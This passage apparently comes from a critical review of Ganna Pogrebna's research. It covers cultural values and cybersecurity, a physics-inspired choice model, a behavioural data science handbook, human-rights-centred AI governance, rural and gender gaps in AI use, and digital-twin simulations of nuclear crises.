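| Intellectual autonomy | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The results for embeddedness and affective autonomy remained significant after Kharlamov and Pogrebna controlled for national income, but the result for intellectual autonomy became borderline. They sorted countries into only four income bands and based their significance tests on those four groups, and tests with so few groups tend to make results look more certain than they are.

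The last two columns of the table suggest a simpler explanation. Values are much more closely related to the general quality of government than to cybersecurity. Countries with high autonomy scores tend to have effective governments, and an effective government is likely to have cybersecurity laws and agencies. If so, citizens' online habits may have little to do with the link between values and cybersecurity.

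Kharlamov and Pogrebna's evidence on online risk-taking came mainly from earlier comparisons of three countries, in which Chinese participants took more risks online than Americans, and Americans more than British people. They did not measure online risk-taking across the 74 countries.

National averages can also hide differences within a country. Kharlamov and Pogrebna acknowledge that groups may hold different values, but in multicultural countries the survey covered only the dominant group. And a pattern across countries need not hold for individuals. Even if countries that value pleasure regulate more, a person who values pleasure isn't necessarily careless with passwords.

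### Choices modelled on magnets

At Charles Sturt, Pogrebna returned to probabilistic choice with the physicist Ivan Maksymov. In *The Physics of Preference* (2023), they noted that such choices resemble the behaviour of a tiny magnet. As the electric current through a thin magnetic layer increases, the layer's magnetisation gradually reverses direction, following an S-shaped curve. People choosing between a gamble and a rising sure sum produce a similar curve, with a range in the middle where they waver. In five sets of laboratory choices, between 73% and 98% of participants had such a range.

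Maksymov and Pogrebna also fitted the model to 486 decisions by 78 people who played a video game version of *Deal or No Deal*. The players kept their own box 63% of the time, which is consistent with the weak endowment effect she had found among television contestants. The model reproduced the curve well, but only because the researchers set the strength of the magnetic field separately for each of its 13 points, a method that could match almost any curve. They acknowledge that the model should be able to approximate any decision process that can be drawn as a continuous curve, and do not claim that the brain works like a magnet. To show that the physics adds something, they would need to fit the settings to one group of choices and use them to predict another.

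### The Cambridge handbook

Pogrebna's largest attempt to define the field is *The Cambridge Handbook of Behavioural Data Science* (2026), which she edited with Thomas Hills, a psychologist at Warwick. They divide most of its 44 chapters among human behaviour, algorithmic behaviour, systems and culture, and applications. The first three are the strands from her essay. Individual chapters cover anthropomorphic learning, cybersecurity, theories of risky choice, the conversational abilities of ChatGPT, and cryptocurrency traders. Another uses quantum mechanics to model optical illusions and the spread of opinions, and one examines whether people who live near beautiful scenery report better health.

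In her essay, Pogrebna expected *The Cambridge Handbook of Behavioural Data Science* to come out in 2021 or 2022. Hills and Pogrebna published it on 18 June 2026, at 834 pages, up from the 650 in Cambridge University Press's advance listing. Some of the chapter titles reflect the delay. One chapter is about measuring the intelligence of chatbots "Pre-Chat GPT", and two cover ethics and governance, one for the period before the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and one for the period after it.

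## What does she say about the risks and governance of AI?

Pogrebna's fullest statement on AI governance is a 2019 paper with two colleagues at Birmingham, the legal scholar Karen Yeung and the computer scientist Andrew Howes. She has since turned to narrower subjects, such as rural access to AI, women's distrust of it, and its use in nuclear crises. In the 2019 paper and her two nuclear reports, the danger comes from unaccountable companies and from people who trust machines too much, and none of the three covers AI that pursues its own goals.

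### Human rights instead of ethics codes

By 2019 many technology companies had published ethics codes for AI, but each company could pick its own principles and nobody could punish it for ignoring them. In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) called for an end to "ethics washing", the critics' name for codes that make a company look responsible while it puts off regulation. The final version appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in July 2020.

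They accept that self-regulation sometimes works. American nuclear power companies policed one another effectively after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because a second accident at any plant would have hurt them all. But the first AI company to reach a market can gain a lasting advantage, so AI companies probably won't keep voluntary promises that slow them down.

Yeung and colleagues want international human rights law to be the standard instead. Its main attraction is that it has a method for settling conflicts between principles, which the ethics codes lack. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict free expression only by law, for one of the purposes the article lists, and no more than necessary. Suppose a platform's algorithm deletes posts to protect people's privacy. A code that includes both privacy and openness would not settle whether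 the deletion is justified. A human rights lawyer would ask whether it has a legal basis and whether a smaller step, such as hiding a name, would be enough. The lawyer could also look up how courts have decided similar cases.

The proposal has four parts, all of which the law would make compulsory:

1. **Design and deliberation.** Developers consider human rights from the start. If a system poses a high risk, they consult the people it will affect and redesign it to reduce the risk.
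2. **Assessment, testing and evaluation.** Developers test the system and its training data throughout its life, and review the design when someone reports harm.
3. **Independent oversight, investigation and sanction.** A regulator with technical staff can inspect systems and punish violations.
4. **Traceability, evidence and proof.** Developers keep design records and test reports, and the system logs what it does, so that outsiders can audit it.

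The model for oversight comes from industries such as offshore oil drilling. The operator of a rig has to write a "safety case", in which it identifies the major hazards, explains how it will control them, and argues that the controls are good enough. The regulator can reject the argument, and later checks that the controls work. The operator also has a general duty of care, so it can't defend itself just by showing that it filled in the forms.

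If this approach were applied to AI, a company that wanted to sell facial recognition to the police might have to show how it had checked for higher error rates in some ethnic groups, and why the remaining intrusion on privacy was proportionate. The law could require a licence before anyone uses systems this sensitive.

The hardest step is to turn an abstract right into something an engineer can test. Yeung and colleagues expect this to be easier for privacy, non-discrimination and some rights to a fair procedure, but "fiendishly difficult" for freedom of expression, conscience and association. A regulator can measure whether facial recognition makes more mistakes with one group than another, but has no comparable test for whether a news feed respects freedom of conscience. The scheme therefore looks most workable for decisions about individuals, such as bail or welfare benefits, and weaker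 against political manipulation through social media. Yet one of the first examples they give is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigners used Facebook data to target voters.

Yeung and colleagues mention in a footnote that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A good regulator would challenge that evidence, but would need staff who understand both machine learning and human rights law. Yeung and colleagues concede that few universities train people in both.

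Other scholars have debated the choice of human rights as a basis for governing AI. *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* offers a rebuttal to complaints that these rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, also discusses regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. This is a serious difficulty for a proposal that relies on a European convention, since many of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese. Yeung and colleagues agree that international cooperation would be necessary.

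They also expect companies to object that regulation will stifle innovation and kill start-ups. They reply that limits on emissions helped create a market for cleaner technology. That example shows that regulation can encourage some kinds of innovation, but it doesn't show that a small company could afford to write a safety case. Their better answer is that low-risk systems would face lighter demands.

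They wrote that safety-critical systems did not use AI because nobody could prove mathematically that it meets its specification (formal verification). That passage is now out of date, because driverless taxis carry passengers without such a proof.

### The Council of Europe study

Pogrebna had a smaller part in a related study on who should be responsible when AI causes harm, written for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation where she had once been a trainee. Yeung is listed as the sole author in the French edition, *Responsabilité et IA* (Yeung, 2019). She wrote it for a committee of 13 experts, including herself but not Pogrebna, and thanks Pogrebna and Howes in a footnote for their contributions. The Council of Europe's English draft from November 2018 has the same credit. The British research-assessment record for the Council of Europe's *Responsibility and AI* (2019)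 lists no additional authors. Pogrebna was therefore a contributor rather than a co-author, and the footnote does not specify what she contributed.

This matters because readers might otherwise attribute the study's positions to her. Yeung rejects the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame for what an AI system does because it acts partly independently of its makers. She argues that this idea focuses on the developer's conduct and neglects the victim. In her view, the companies that profit from AI should be held responsible for the harm it causes, and people whose human rights it violates should not have to prove fault.

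### Rural communities and women

In October 2022, a few months after Pogrebna started at Charles Sturt University, *Nature* published a short piece by the journalist Plackett (2022), *The rural areas missing out on AI opportunities*, about Pogrebna's view that the AI revolution is overlooking remote communities. Her earlier point that most AI research happens in cities is not evidence of how much people in rural areas use AI.

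AI use is hard to measure. The University of Melbourne's *AI and the periphery*, on rural businesses in Australia, cites a figure that one in five small and medium-sized firms report using AI. The true share must be higher, because common accounting and design programs have AI built in, and a farmer may use it every week without knowing. The figure also comes without an urban equivalent, so it can't show a gap between rural and urban firms.

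Pogrebna's concern about whether AI suits rural users may be better founded. A tool that developers have tested only in cities might work badly on a farm with a poor internet connection. In *Human behaviour, digital twins and resilient cybersecurity with Prof Ganna Pogrebna*, an episode of the podcast Technology & Security, she discussed the dilemmas of small businesses that buy AI tools off the shelf, and recommended designing technology with its users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing in Kansas* recommends that state agencies check how high-impact AI tools would affect rural areas before adopting them.

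In *Newsweek* in July 2025, Pogrebna argued that misogyny in algorithms and bad early experiences put women off AI for a long time, and so widen the gap between men's and women's use of technology. For example, if a biased program marks down a woman's job application, she might avoid the next AI tool.

There is good evidence that women used generative AI less than men, at least up to 2024. Deccan Chronicle's *AI and Women* reports a Harvard Business School review of 18 studies, in which women were 22% less likely than men to use it. Women made up about 42% of visitors to the ChatGPT and Perplexity websites between 2022 and 2024, and 27% of those who downloaded the ChatGPT app. *The AI Gender Gap* (2025), an International Trademark Association interview, cites Harvard research in which women used AI less even when they had equal access.

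None of this shows that bad experiences are the cause. Equal access rules out one explanation, but women may do different jobs from men, or expect colleagues to judge them more harshly for using AI. To test Pogrebna's explanation, researchers would need to follow people from their first use of AI and see whether those who encountered bias were more likely to stop using it.

One of her remedies is the "inclusion rider", a contract clause that requires a certain level of representation. This could change who builds AI systems, but it wouldn't by itself remove bias from the data those systems use.

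### A digital twin of a nuclear crisis

In a September 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article, Pogrebna and the strategy consultant Graham Kenny recommended that executives use digital twins to make better strategic decisions. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system, used to test decisions before making them. For example, an engineer might build one of a jet engine and update it with readings from the engine's sensors.

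She was already applying the idea to nuclear weapons. Between October 2024 and February 2025, her institute at Charles Sturt and the European Leadership Network tested a prototype with experts on nuclear policy and new technology. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) describe the prototype as a model of some aspects of high-level nuclear decision-making. It covers AI, deepfakes and cyberattacks. They propose a fuller version that would use current intelligence, test command and communication systems against attack, and trace how leaders reach their decisions.

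The kind of accident they want to prevent might start with an AI warning system that mistakes a routine military exercise for attack preparations. Leaders, who have only minutes to respond and can't see how the system reached its conclusion, treat it as fact and put their forces on alert, which alarms the other side. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises a similar worry about neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain and may not be repeatable.

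Officials could use a digital twin to replay the crisis and change one thing at a time. They might add a second source that contradicts the warning, or give the leader a more sceptical adviser. If groups kept escalating until they saw the second source, planners would know to build in an independent check. Pogrebna and her colleagues also want AI tools tested in realistic simulations before anyone uses them in a live nuclear system, and they want humans to stay in charge.

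Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop where groups played through the same crisis three times. Participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers.

1. In the first round, they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions.
2. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
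3. In the third, these threats remained, but the system also warned players where bias might affect their thinking. It did not recommend a decision.

Participants identified seven biases that matter in a nuclear crisis. Leaders may overestimate their control over events, assume bad faith, see only their own weapons as defensive, fill gaps in the evidence with what they already believe, defer to senior colleagues, trust their own judgement too much, or plan for the worst case. Pogrebna and Paul also reprint a chart from the *Big Bad Bias Book* (2025), in which Pogrebna and the computer scientist Karen Renaud describe more than 200 biases. The chart includes loss aversion and the endowment effect, which Pogrebna had found weak or absent among game-show contestants.

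A long list of biases makes mistakes easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict. We can attribute a leader's waiting too long to overconfidence and her striking too early to worst-case thinking, but a useful theory would predict which mistake she was likely to make.

Participants tended to accept AI's output when it agreed with them and set it aside when it didn't. One said that it "confirmed what we were already thinking". Pogrebna and Paul therefore call AI a "bias modulator", which can strengthen a bias or expose it. An accurate AI adviser may not be enough to prevent a mistake, because leaders may ignore it when they are wrong.

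The evidence is thin, though, because Pogrebna and Paul rely on what participants said about the exercise and about real crises, and do not report how many groups escalated in each round. Every group saw the bias warnings only in the third round, after two attempts at the same crisis, so any improvement could have come from practice. A fairer test would have some groups play the third round without the warnings.

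An even bigger problem is that nobody can check the model's most important predictions. A company can compare a digital twin's sales forecast with next month's sales, but nuclear crises are rare, and Pogrebna and colleagues note that experts disagree even about which events to count. Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of nuclear use per crisis and another gives 2%. The chance of twenty crises in a row passing without nuclear use is 82% if the first model is right and 67% if the second is, so even a long peaceful record would barely help us choose between them.

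A model can reproduce what happened in the Cuban Missile Crisis and still be wrong about what would have happened under a different president. Researchers can check some parts of the model, such as how a communications network copes with a simulated cyberattack or how officials react to a false alarm in an exercise. The prototype is most useful for this kind of work and for training, while its estimates of the risk of war would deserve much less trust.

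Pogrebna and colleagues acknowledge that digital twins could also make things worse. For example, a government could feed in hostile assumptions about its rival and use the result to justify striking first. They recommend that the nuclear powers discuss rules for the technology and that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty set up a working group on it. But governments will probably share little about their twins, because one detailed enough to reveal the weaknesses of a country's command system would be very valuable to an enemy.

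### People and machines

The notes to the Technology & Security podcast summarise another of Pogrebna's views as "Human intuition still outpaces AI for spotting new cyber threats." The notes are undated but mention her nuclear work, so the interview probably took place in late 2024 or after. Her claim fits her research on threat hunting. A program trained on past attacks may overlook one unlike them, whereas an employee may notice that a message from her boss sounds odd.

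The notes give no figures to support this, and AI is improving so quickly that a comparison with the systems of 2024 would be a poor guide to those of 2026. Her 2026 report also gives reason for caution about intuition. Its participants thought that leaders in a crisis would settle on an early interpretation and dismiss the alternatives, and a security analyst under pressure could do the same. To settle the question, researchers could give experienced analysts and current AI systems the same unfamiliar attacks, mixed with harmless activity, and count each group's missed attacks and false alarms.
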